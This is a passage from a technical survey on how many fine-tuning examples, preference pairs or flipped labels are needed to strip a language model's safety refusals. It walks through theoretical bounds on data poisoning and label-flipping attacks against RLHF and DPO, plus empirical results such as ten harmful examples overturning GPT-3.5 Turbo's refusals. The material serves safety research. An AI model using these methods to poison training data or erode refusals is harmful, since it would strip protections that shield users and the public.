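Specifying the exact weights of a real model would take far more examples. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each hold 112 billion bits, while an example of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold at most about 16,600 bits. A deterministic training procedure cannot produce more different models than there are different datasets, so nearly all settings of the weights would take at least 6.7 million such examples to specify. Most of that information would distinguish between models that behave the same way. *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with computer programs,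 many of which do the same thing. A teacher who does not know that two programs are equivalent may search for examples that separate them when none exist.

A behavioral target avoids this waste, but a refusal rate alone is too loose. A more careful version is

$$T = \{\,\theta : r(\theta) \le \tau \ \text{ and }\ c(\theta) \ge (1-\delta)\, c(\theta_0)\,\}$$

where $r$ is the refusal rate on unseen harmful requests, $\tau$ the threshold, $c$ a measure of capability that includes writing coherently, and $\delta$ the loss of capability that still counts as success. The capability condition shrinks $T$, so it may raise the number of examples needed.

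### A model that answers only the requests in its training data

A model trained on ten harmful requests might answer those ten and refuse all others. Its training loss would be close to zero, but it would be outside $T$ because the refusal rate is measured only on unseen requests. How much these must differ from the training requests is also a choice. Rewordings of the ten would test very little, but requests involving other kinds of harm would show whether the model had lost its general tendency to refuse.

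An average refusal rate over unseen requests can also hide how consistently a model refuses each one. One model might always refuse 90 requests out of 100 and always answer the other ten. Another might refuse each request nine times out of ten. Both have a refusal rate of 90%, but with the second model, someone who makes any one of the requests ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

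*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore reports a quantile of the harm on each prompt as well as an average, in tests where half the fine-tuning data was harmful. The quantile is the 90th percentile for Qwen models but only the median for Llama, because Llama's higher quantiles were close to the maximum under every defence tested. If $T$ depended on the worst tenth of prompts, the Llama model could be in $T$ under all of those defences, even if its average harm was low.

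### A model that stops refusing and stops making sense

Refusals also disappear when training destroys a model's ability to answer anything. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well open-weight models resist such changes, counts a model as overturned only if it also keeps at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this requirement, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful after one kind of training had dropped from 59% to 18% on that test, well below the required score of about 53%.

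Automated judges can mistake this kind of damage for harmfulness. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks. One dataset, ARC, consists of school science questions whose answers are single letters. After Qwen-4B trained on ARC, the share of its responses that a safety classifier flagged as harmful rose from 27.01% to 48.74%. But when the researchers read the responses of models trained on ARC, they found that many were just a single letter, and that the classifier had flagged many of these as unsafe.

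The same Qwen-4B model's accuracy on ARC had risen from 78.15% to 86.89%, so it would have passed a capability test based on the training task. MMLU-Pro is also multiple-choice, so a model that answers everything with one letter might also stay within a limit based on that benchmark. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of responses to safety prompts. Perplexity is high when a second language model assigns the text a low probability.

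Coherent responses are easier to judge, but a response that doesn't refuse is not necessarily harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge to check only whether the model had complied. For models trained on a general instruction dataset, this judge generally marked more responses as compliant than the classifier marked as harmful, so some responses were neither refusals nor unsafe. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

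The choice of test requests can reverse the conclusion. After training on math problems, Llama-8B looked much safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

A target based on refusals can count very different answers as equal successes. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use against a relative, and their judge recorded both as complying. One model produced a mild remark about the economy, which a toxicity detector scored at 0.040 out of 1. The other produced a list of abuse that scored 0.899.

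### A model whose score depends on chance

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which software generates from a starting number called a seed. To measure how much the seed matters, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets of 14,624 examples each. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. They ran each combination with five seeds, saved the model after each of five passes over the data, and tested the resulting 150 models on 440 unsafe requests.

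Fine-tuning on the original datasets made the models comply more often in every case, but the size of the increase was uncertain. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. If success required at least 80% compliance, the same dataset would count as a redirecting set with one seed but not the other.

Testing also adds randomness, because models usually pick each token by chance. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times, its scores varied, and they generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

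Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found similar variation in four aligned models without any further training. Larsen gave each model 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling configurations, combining five seeds with four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens). A judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance, and for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 configurations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label only 92.5% of the time. Part of the variation came from the judge, since using a different one raised the share of prompts with changing labels for that model from 27.3% to 32%. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and the most stable for requests about self-harm.

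The definition therefore has to include a probability. If $q$ is the chance of success that someone requires, the number becomes

$$N_q(T) = \min\{\,|D| : \Pr[\mathcal{A}(\theta_0, D) \in T] \ge q\,\}$$

with the probability taken over the randomness in training. An attacker with an open-weight model can settle for a low $q$ and try again. A dataset that works half the time will work at least once in five independent runs with probability 97%. For a provider, even a 1% chance of success may be too much, so a lower bound is useful for protection only if it holds at small values of $q$. An experiment that reports one run gives a rough idea of $q$ at best.

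### Examples, repetitions and tokens

The size of a dataset also depends on what counts as one example, even for the simplest learners. The support vector machine in the previous section needed ten examples to learn exact weights, but these could have been ten copies of one example, because each copy contributes separately to the weights. That dataset has ten examples if copies count separately and one if they do not.

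Fine-tuning usually uses each example several times. With $m$ examples, $k$ passes over the data and batches of $b$ examples, training takes about $km/b$ gradient steps, each of which changes the weights once. A hundred examples used once and ten examples used ten times therefore take the same number of steps. The larger set has more variety, but reporting only "ten examples" omits the fact that each was used ten times.

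Examples also differ in length. In the datasets that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, the average response is one token long in ARC and 676 tokens long in Alpaca, the general instruction dataset. The supervised loss includes a term for every token of the response, so an average Alpaca example contains as many training targets as 676 ARC examples. Longer examples also cost more to train on. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on one of their datasets and $17.42 on the other, which had the same number of examples but fewer tokens.

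Someone could also join ten examples into one long document and report a dataset of size one. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a learner what a demonstrator is trying to achieve. It lets dataset size mean either the number of actions (tokens, for a language model) or the number of action sequences (responses). Ferri and colleagues measure their teaching sets by total size instead of by the number of examples, so joining examples would reduce the reported size little, if at all.

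### Bits of feedback

Examples are even harder to count in reinforcement learning, because the model writes the responses itself. The dataset may contain only prompts, and the model learns about the goal from the scores its responses receive. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* roughly estimates that supervised training supplies about one bit of information per response token, while the usual reinforcement learning methods supply about one bit per response, regardless of length. By that estimate, a 500-token demonstration would carry about as much information as 500 scored responses.

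Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, make the second figure more precise. If each response is scored as right or wrong, the scores for $k$ responses to a prompt supply at most $k$ bits, and fewer when the result is predictable. When 99 answers out of 100 are wrong, a score carries about 0.08 bits on average. They also argue that much of the information in a demonstration, such as its exact wording, is irrelevant to the task, and that supervised training cannot separate this from the information that matters.

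One experiment suggests that a large change in behavior can require very little information. Researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model of about 7 billion parameters on 7,500 school math problems while allowing only 13 numbers, 208 bits in all, to change. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Most of the ability must already have been in the model, since 208 bits could hold very little mathematics. The experiment did not test refusals, but a model that knows how to answer a harmful request and is trained to withhold the answer is in a similar position.

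### One prompt, many responses

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that reinforcement learning on a single harmful prompt had shifted the safety behavior of 15 language models from six families, ranging from 7 to 20 billion parameters. The prompt was unlabeled, meaning it came with no response for the model to copy, and it was mild compared with many test requests. After training on it, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B became more permissive in every category of a standard safety benchmark, including kinds of harm unrelated to the prompt. Microsoft also says that such changes need not make a model less useful.

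This dataset contains only one prompt, but it is much larger if we count responses. In each round of training, the model generated several new responses to that prompt, each response received a score, and the scores were used to update the model's weights.

A harmless experiment gives an idea of how large the hidden part can be. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small Qwen model on one math problem. Its score on a test of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. At each step, the model produced 1,024 responses to its single problem, and it did not begin to overfit until after about 1,400 steps. By then it had produced some 1.4 million responses, more than in two other math experiments that used thousands of problems:

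| Experiment | Distinct prompts | Scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | about 1,400,000 |
| Morris and colleagues | 7,500 | 90,000 |
| Thinking Machines | about 10,000 | 320,000 |

The count of one also leaves out the search for the problem, since Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems to rank them. The search may not have been essential, because almost every problem they tried produced a large improvement on its own. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that a single well-chosen math problem can also improve a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, so broad effects from one prompt are not limited to safety.

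Bits of feedback are also an imperfect unit. Wang and colleagues' model was solving its one training problem almost every time before step 100, so the scores carried little new information after that, yet its test results kept improving for more than a thousand steps. In another run, they gave no reward and only encouraged the model to vary its output, and its test score still rose by 27.4 points. Much of the gain in some of their runs came from correcting the format of the model's answers. Training can bring out a behavior that the model is already close to producing, even with almost no information about what anyone wants.

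In Microsoft's experiment, the information about what the trainers wanted came from the scores. The definition of $N(T)$ treats whatever produces the scores as part of the procedure $\mathcal{A}$, so none of that information counts toward the size of $D$. In the extreme case, a procedure could ignore its dataset and load an already compliant model from a disk, and the minimum would be zero. Goldman and Kearns excluded the same kind of trick when they barred teacher and learner from agreeing on a code. A minimum number of examples is meaningful only if the procedure is fixed without the target in mind, or if the count includes what the procedure itself contributes.

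The most useful unit depends on what is scarce. For a provider whose staff review uploads, it is the amount of text they have to read. For an attacker with their own hardware, it is computing time, which depends on the number of tokens and generated responses, and hardly at all on the number of distinct prompts. A mathematical lower bound needs a unit whose influence on the weights is limited. In supervised training, capping the number of examples, their length and the number of passes can limit that influence. In reinforcement learning, the trainer can generate as many scored responses as they choose from a single prompt, so capping the number of prompts does not by itself limit how much the model can change.

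## Bounds on the data needed to redirect a policy

Nobody can predict what a large language model would learn from every possible dataset, so researchers have proved results about $N(T)$ for simpler policies that score each response by a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number describing a prompt and a response together. The earliest results are for learners that copy demonstrations, and later ones are for learners trained on preferences.

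### Copying demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation, which roboticists call behavior cloning. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches such a learner a whole policy. The learner describes each pair of a situation $s$ and an action $a$ by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$. It has a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. For a language model, the situation would be the prompt and the action would be the response.

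A demonstration shows the learner the right action in one situation. It rules out all weights under which another action would score at least as high, so the weights that survive satisfy

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(s,a) - \phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

for every demonstrated pair $(s,a)$ and every other action $b$. As in Goldman and Kearns's setting, the teacher has to eliminate all weights that would lead to a wrong action anywhere. To do so, it can only pick situations from a fixed list and show the target action in each.

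Many of these inequalities are redundant, because if two of them hold, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The teacher therefore needs only the feature differences that are not sums of positive multiples of others. These lie along the edges, called extreme rays, of the cone that all the differences generate. Bharti and colleagues proved that a set of demonstrations teaches the policy if and only if it supplies a difference along every extreme ray. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of situations needed to cover all the extreme rays.

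They illustrate this with a game on a board of six slots, each either empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player must take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two are enough to teach the rule to a learner whose only features are the slot number and the number of edges. In one, the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6, which shows that a single edge outweighs five slots. The other has a tie between neighboring slots, which shows that further right is better. These two facts determine the correct choice on every other board.

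The number of demonstrations saved depends entirely on the geometry. In another example from the same paper, the situations are numbered from 2 to 44, and demonstrating one situation makes it unnecessary to demonstrate another only if the other's number divides the first's. The teacher then has to demonstrate all 22 situations from 23 to 44, about half of the total.

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard when there are more than two actions, but a greedy method finds a set that is larger by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. If the only actions are refusing and complying, each demonstration gives one difference, and the teacher needs exactly one demonstration for each extreme ray. A follow-up paper, *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners* (2024), shows that the same set is the smallest that works for every learner that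 fits its demonstrations, whichever of the surviving weights it selects.

These results have no starting point. Before the first demonstration, the learner treats all weights as equally possible.

### Adding preference pairs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, include the starting point. In their problem, a developer starts from a reference policy $\mu$ and trains on a dataset $\overline{D}$ of $\overline{n}$ preference pairs. An attacker who knows the learner, the data and the reference policy adds a set $D$ of further pairs, and wants the result to be close to a target policy $\pi^\dagger$:

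$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \pi^\dagger - \pi_L \rVert_1^2 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \pi_L = L(\overline{D} \cup D,\ \mu)$$

Here $L$ is the training procedure. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities over all responses, averaged over prompts. It is twice the distance used earlier to define a target set around a single policy, again averaged over prompts.

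To make the problem solvable, Nika and colleagues assume that the reward model is linear, $r(x,y) = \omega \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and that policies are log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y')}}$$

The feature lists $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fixed, and training changes only the weights $\omega$ or $\theta$. This is roughly what happens when a developer trains only the last layer of a network.

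They also assume that the attacker can find a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. For a language model, the attacker would have to write a second response whose internal representation differs from the first's in a chosen direction and by a chosen amount. Strictly, this conflicts with their assumption that every feature vector has length at most 1, because two such vectors can differ by at most 2. In some settings, the conflict considerably changes the number of pairs needed.

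### Upper bounds for RLHF

RLHF first fits a reward model to the preference pairs. With a linear reward and a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2$, this step is logistic regression on feature differences, so Liu and Zhu's count for exact weights carries over. Let $\omega^\dagger$ be a reward vector that leads the second step of RLHF to the target policy. If there is no earlier data, the attacker needs at most

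$$\left\lceil \frac{\lambda \lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2}{\xi_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

pairs, where $\xi_{\max} \approx 0.2785$ is Liu and Zhu's constant $\tau_{\max}$. This is only an upper bound, because some other reward vector might lead to a policy within the tolerance and take fewer pairs to teach.

With $\overline{n}$ earlier pairs and one response per prompt, the bound becomes

$$\left\lceil \frac{\lambda \lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2\overline{n}\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{\xi_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

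The added term covers the worst case for the attacker, in which every earlier pair opposes the target as strongly as possible. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a reward vector of length 1, one pair is enough when there is no earlier data, and the bound rises to 719 pairs when there are 100 earlier pairs.

Nika and colleagues also give a version in terms of the KL divergence between the target and the reference policy. Its leading term grows with the square of $\beta\,(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger \| \mu) - \varepsilon')$, where $\varepsilon'$ is a tolerance. Doubling the divergence roughly quadruples this term if the other quantities stay the same. The result leaves out a constant factor, so it cannot be used to calculate the number of pairs. The term for earlier data is also uncertain, since it contains $\overline{n}$ in the theorem and $\overline{n}^2$ in the proof.

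If the developer drops the KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), the trained policy always gives the response with the highest reward. For this case and no earlier data, the bound is

$$\left\lceil \frac{(\varepsilon')^2\, \lambda\, S A}{\xi_{\max}\, \sigma_{\min}^2} \right\rceil$$

where $S$ is the number of prompts, $A$ the number of responses, $\varepsilon'$ the margin by which the target policy must beat its rivals, and $\sigma_{\min}$ a measure of how distinct their features are. For a language model, $SA$ would be astronomically large. But any positive margin will do, and a small enough one brings the bound down to a single pair, just as shorter weight vectors did for Liu and Zhu's decision boundaries.

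### The bound for DPO

For DPO, Nika and colleagues add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_\mu\rVert^2$, where $\theta_\mu$ is the reference policy's weight vector. With log-linear policies, the loss simplifies to

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(\theta - \theta_\mu)\cdot \Delta_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_\mu\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. If we write $v = \theta - \theta_\mu$, this is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty that pulls $v$ toward zero. Liu and Zhu's count therefore applies again, with $v$ in place of the target weights.

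The attacker does not have to reach the target weights $\theta^\dagger$ exactly. Nika and colleagues draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon'}$ around them and count anything inside it as success. The nearest point of the ball is at a distance of $\lVert\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\rVert - \sqrt{\varepsilon'}$ from the start, so with no earlier data the number of pairs is

$$\hat{n}_{\text{DPO}} = 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi_{\max}}\left(\lVert\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\rVert - \sqrt{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 \right\rceil$$

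Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.25$, which makes the radius 0.5. If the target is at distance 10, the policy has to move 9.5, and

$$2\left\lceil \frac{0.1 \times 9.5^2}{2 \times 0.2785} \right\rceil = 2\,\lceil 16.2 \rceil = 34$$

If the target is at distance 1, the policy has to move only 0.5, and the same calculation gives $2\,\lceil 0.045 \rceil = 2$ pairs. A target ten times as far away takes 17 times as many pairs. Without rounding, the ratio would be 361.

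The formula always gives an even number because the proof builds its dataset from two equal halves, which isn't necessary. In terms of $v$, the learner is plain logistic regression, for which 33 pairs and 1 pair are enough, so the formula is slightly too high to be a strict lower bound.

More importantly, the upper and lower bounds hold for different values of $\varepsilon'$. The attacker's real goal concerns probabilities, and the weights that meet it do not form a ball. For an upper bound, the ball must fit inside the set of successful weights, so that any dataset that brings the learner into the ball succeeds. Nika and colleagues show that $\varepsilon' \le \varepsilon/2$ is small enough. For a lower bound, the ball must contain the whole set, so that any dataset that cannot bring the learner into the ball fails. This requires $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon/\eta_{\min}$, where $\eta_{\min}$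 is small if the probabilities respond only weakly to the weights. For example, if a ball of radius 0.5 fits inside the set but a radius of 3 is needed to contain it, then 34 pairs are enough, but the lower bound guarantees only that at least 18 are needed.

The larger ball may not exist. If the target policy complies with 99% of harmful requests, every policy that complies with more than 99% is also close to it. The weights of these policies can be arbitrarily large, so no ball contains them all unless the weights are bounded.

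### A refusal in one dimension

A policy with a single feature avoids this problem, because we can work out directly how far away the nearest successful policy is. Suppose that complying with a harmful prompt has the feature value 1 and refusing has the value $-1$. The log-odds of complying are then $2\theta$. A model that refuses with probability 0.99 starts at $\theta_\mu \approx -2.3$. It reaches even odds after moving 2.3 and complies with probability 0.99 after moving 4.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the numbers of pairs needed are:

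| Pairs the attacker can use | Refuses less than half the time | Complies at least 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature difference | 2 | 8 |
| Complying preferred to refusing, $\beta = 0.1$ | 3 | 9 |
| Complying preferred to refusing, $\beta = 0.01$ | 24 | 49 |

The first row allows any feature difference. The other rows allow only the difference between complying and refusing, which is the only useful one in this model and has size 2. A pair's pull on the weights is proportional to $\beta$ times its feature difference, so an attacker who could create any difference would make up for a small $\beta$ with a larger difference. An attacker limited to a difference of size 2 needs more pairs instead, 12 times as many in one of these cases.

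All these numbers depend on the penalty $\lambda$, which the standard DPO loss does not include. Without it, one preference pair favoring compliance would be enough here at any $\beta$. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the odds of complying rise, so long enough training would raise those odds past even and to any higher level.

### When the developer has data too

An attacker usually adds to an existing dataset. For DPO with $\overline{n}$ earlier pairs, Nika and colleagues obtain a lower bound by subtracting $\overline{n}$ from the formula above, reasoning that in the best case for the attacker, the earlier pairs are already part of an ideal attack. With 100 earlier pairs, the bound for the target at distance 10 is $34 - 100 = -66$, which is uninformative because the number of added pairs can never be negative.

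The bound is positive only if the target policy is more than about 17 away from the reference policy. With 100,000 earlier pairs, the required distance is about 528. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become vacuous, but argue that target policies are often far from the reference policy in practice. They do not measure these distances for any language model.

The corresponding upper bound is

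$$2\left\lceil (\overline{n}\beta + \lambda)\, \frac{\big|\lVert\overline{\theta} - \theta^\dagger\rVert^2 - (\varepsilon')^2\big|}{2\xi_{\max}\,\lVert\theta^\dagger - \overline{\theta}\rVert}\,\big(3\lVert\theta^\dagger\rVert + \lVert\theta_\mu\rVert + \sqrt{\varepsilon'}\big) \right\rceil$$

where $\overline{\theta}$ is the weight vector that training on the earlier data alone would produce. Suppose that the reference weights are all zero, that the earlier data leaves them there, and that $\beta = 0.1$. For the target at distance 10 with 100 earlier pairs, the upper bound is then about 11,000. The true minimum could be anywhere from zero to that number.

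The upper bounds in this work grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset, but the only lower bound for the setting with earlier data shrinks as the dataset grows. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) therefore overstates the theorems when it summarizes them as showing that an attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the dataset's size. A provider could not conclude from them that a large preference dataset protects a model.

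### Is DPO harder to redirect than RLHF?

Nika and colleagues compare the two methods by dividing their lower bound for DPO by their upper bound for RLHF. If the result is $\kappa$, an attack on DPO takes at least $\kappa$ times as many pairs as the best attack on RLHF. For one response per prompt,

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{\lambda}{\xi_{\max}}\big(\lVert\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\rVert - \sqrt{\varepsilon'}\big)^2 - \overline{n}}{\left\lceil \frac{1}{\xi_{\max}}\big(\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2\overline{n}\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert\big) \right\rceil}$$

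The numerator grows with the distance between the target policy and the reference policy. The paper concludes that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as this distance grows, because DPO tends more strongly to stay near the reference policy.

But the denominator grows with the distance too. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, the reward vector that produces the target is $\omega^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu)$, so its length is $\beta$ times the distance. With no earlier data, $\lambda = 0.1$ and a target at distance 10, the comparison depends heavily on $\beta$:

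| $\beta$ | Length of $\omega^\dagger$ | Pairs sufficient for RLHF | Pairs for DPO by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 34 |
| 1 | 10 | 36 | 34 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO looks far harder to redirect than RLHF. At $\beta = 1$, it no longer does, and RLHF's example count is slightly higher only because it allows no tolerance around the target.

The reason is that $\lambda$ penalizes the reward weights in RLHF but the change in the policy's weights in DPO. For the same behavior, that change is $1/\beta$ times as large as the reward weights, so rewriting the DPO loss in terms of the reward weights turns its penalty from $\lambda$ into $\lambda/\beta^2$. A developer who used $\lambda = 0.1$ for DPO and $\lambda = 10$ for the reward model, with $\beta = 0.1$ in both, would get the same policy from both methods, given the same pairs. So in this simple case the apparent advantage of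 DPO comes from the scale of the penalty. With earlier data, the comparison often fails because $\kappa$ becomes negative whenever the DPO lower bound does.

### Changing labels instead of adding pairs

Some attackers cannot add data. An annotator hired to compare responses, for example, does not choose the prompts or responses and controls only which response to mark as better. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask how few labels such a person would have to change.

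The analysis uses $M$ comparisons and a linear reward model with $d$ fixed features. For each comparison, let $p_i$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. With ten annotators, $p_i = 0.9$ means that nine of them preferred it. The vector $p^O$ holds these probabilities for the honest labels, and $p^A$ holds them for the labels after an attack that produces the reward model the attacker wants. The size of the attack is the sum of $|p^A_i - p^O_i|$ over all comparisons.

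A cheaper attack with the same effect may exist, because of how the reward model learns. Its training ends when

$$\sum_i \Delta_i\, \big(p_i - \sigma(\omega \cdot \Delta_i)\big) = 0$$

where $\Delta_i$ is again the feature difference between the two responses. The labels affect the result only through the sum of $p_i \Delta_i$, which consists of just $d$ numbers. Two sets of labels that give the same $d$ numbers produce the same reward model, however different they look. If $\Phi$ is the table whose columns are the feature differences, the cheapest change $\zeta$ solves

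$$\min_\zeta \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(p^A - p^O), \qquad 0 \le p^O_i + \zeta_i \le 1$$

This is a convex problem, and with this measure of cost it is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

Kusaka and colleagues also derive bounds that don't require solving it. Let $\delta = p^A - p^O$ be the original attack, and let $P\delta$ be the part of it that affects the reward model, found by projecting $\delta$ onto the space spanned by the rows of $\Phi$. The minimum cost is at least

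$$\frac{\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2}{\max_i |(P\delta)_i|}$$

Every change with the right effect has the same projection, $P\delta$, so its inner product with $P\delta$ is always $\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2$. This inner product is at most the $\ell_1$ norm of the change times the largest absolute entry of $P\delta$.

For an upper bound, the attacker could use $P\delta$ itself, provided that $p^O + P\delta$ contains no probability below 0 or above 1. If it does, Kusaka and colleagues mix $P\delta$ with the original attack until every probability is valid:

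$$\min\left\{ \left\lVert \frac{\alpha\,\delta + \bar\alpha\, P\delta}{\alpha + \bar\alpha} \right\rVert_1,\ \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how far $p^O + P\delta$ falls outside the permitted range, and $\bar\alpha$ is how far the attack's own probabilities are from 0 and 1. If the attack makes some comparison unanimous, $\bar\alpha$ is zero, and the bound is no better than the number of examples in the original attack when mixing is necessary.

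An example with four comparisons and one feature illustrates the bounds. The feature differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and nine of ten annotators prefer the first response in each comparison. The trained reward weight is about 1.46. An attacker can bring it to zero, so that the reward model has no preference, by reducing the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response from 0.9 to 0.1 in each of the last three comparisons. The total change is $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, or 24 changed labels.

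The projection of this attack is $P\delta = (-0.6, -0.2, -0.2, -0.2)$. The sum of its squares is 0.48 and its largest entry has absolute value 0.6, so the lower bound is $0.48/0.6 = 0.8$. Adding the projection to the original labels gives 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, which are all valid, so the upper bound is $0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2$. The true minimum is 0.8, which the attacker reaches by moving only the first comparison, from 0.9 to 0.1. Its feature difference is three times as large as the others', so changing eight labels there has the same effect as changing 24 on the other comparisons.

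### Many comparisons and few features

The attacker in this example had four labels to adjust and only one equation to satisfy. In general there are $M$ labels and at most $d$ independent equations, so when $M$ is much larger than $d$, many different label changes have the same effect. The projection of a change unrelated to the features keeps, on average, only about $d/M$ of the change's squared length. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to a fixed reward model never reduces the label changes an attack needs, as long as the same target remains possible. In their tests on artificial data, attacks could be carried out with fewer label changes once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

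On real preference data the savings were smaller. Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that makes a model's answers longer by changing 5% of the labels, then trained three whole models with DPO on the original and reduced attacks. Their method cut the number of changed labels by 8.2% to 13.4%, depending on the model, on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the cut was 20.0% to 30.4%, which in the best case means about 5,600 changes instead of 8,000. The method saved nothing on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models' internal representations had features (3,072 to 5,120).

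The reduced attacks were not always equivalent to the originals. For the smallest model on the largest dataset, the reduced attack made answers 27% longer instead of 55%. The theory allows fractional changes in probability, but a single annotator's label is binary, so the changes must be rounded, which alters the result. The theory also assumes that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that in some cases they do not.

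Yang and colleagues study changes to whole labels for DPO with log-linear policies. Changing one label shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector of length at most $2\beta$, whatever the current policy. For training to produce the target policy, the changes must together cancel the gradient $g^\dagger$ of the unaltered data at that policy, so the attacker needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ changes. For example, a gradient of length 10 with $\beta = 0.1$ requires at least 50. Unlike the lower bound for added pairs, this one does not subtract the size of the dataset. But it assumes that some set of changes cancels the gradient exactly. Such a set may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard in general.

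Kusaka and colleagues' guarantees become much weaker when training can change the features as well as the weights on them, as ordinary fine-tuning does. In the worst case, training could produce features that reduce the $d$ equations the attacker must satisfy to one, however many features the model has. They consider this case too pessimistic for practice, since such features may not exist and training may not find them. However, it gives the only lower bound they have for a model that trains all its weights.

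## How many examples it has taken in experiments

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Ten examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests, and the training cost less than 20 cents. Other researchers have since run similar experiments on newer models, using ten to several hundred harmful examples.

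### The first counts

Qi and colleagues measured the damage with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. None of these requests appeared in the training data. GPT-4 received the policy, the request, the model's response and a scoring guide, and rated the response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of the 330 requests whose responses were rated 5, so a response rated 4 doesn't count. The models always picked their most probable next token, which removed most of the randomness in testing but not the randomness in training.

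Ten examples produced nearly all of the increase in GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate, which rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The rate was 87.0% with 50 examples, a difference of only six requests from the result with ten, and 91.8% with 100.

Llama-2-7b-Chat started with a harmfulness rate of 0.3%, or one request out of 330. The rate rose to 50.0% with ten examples, 80.3% with 50 and 80.0% with 100. The ten examples were therefore enough to overturn its refusals if that means a rate of at least 50%, but not if it means at least 80%, which the model reached with 50 examples.

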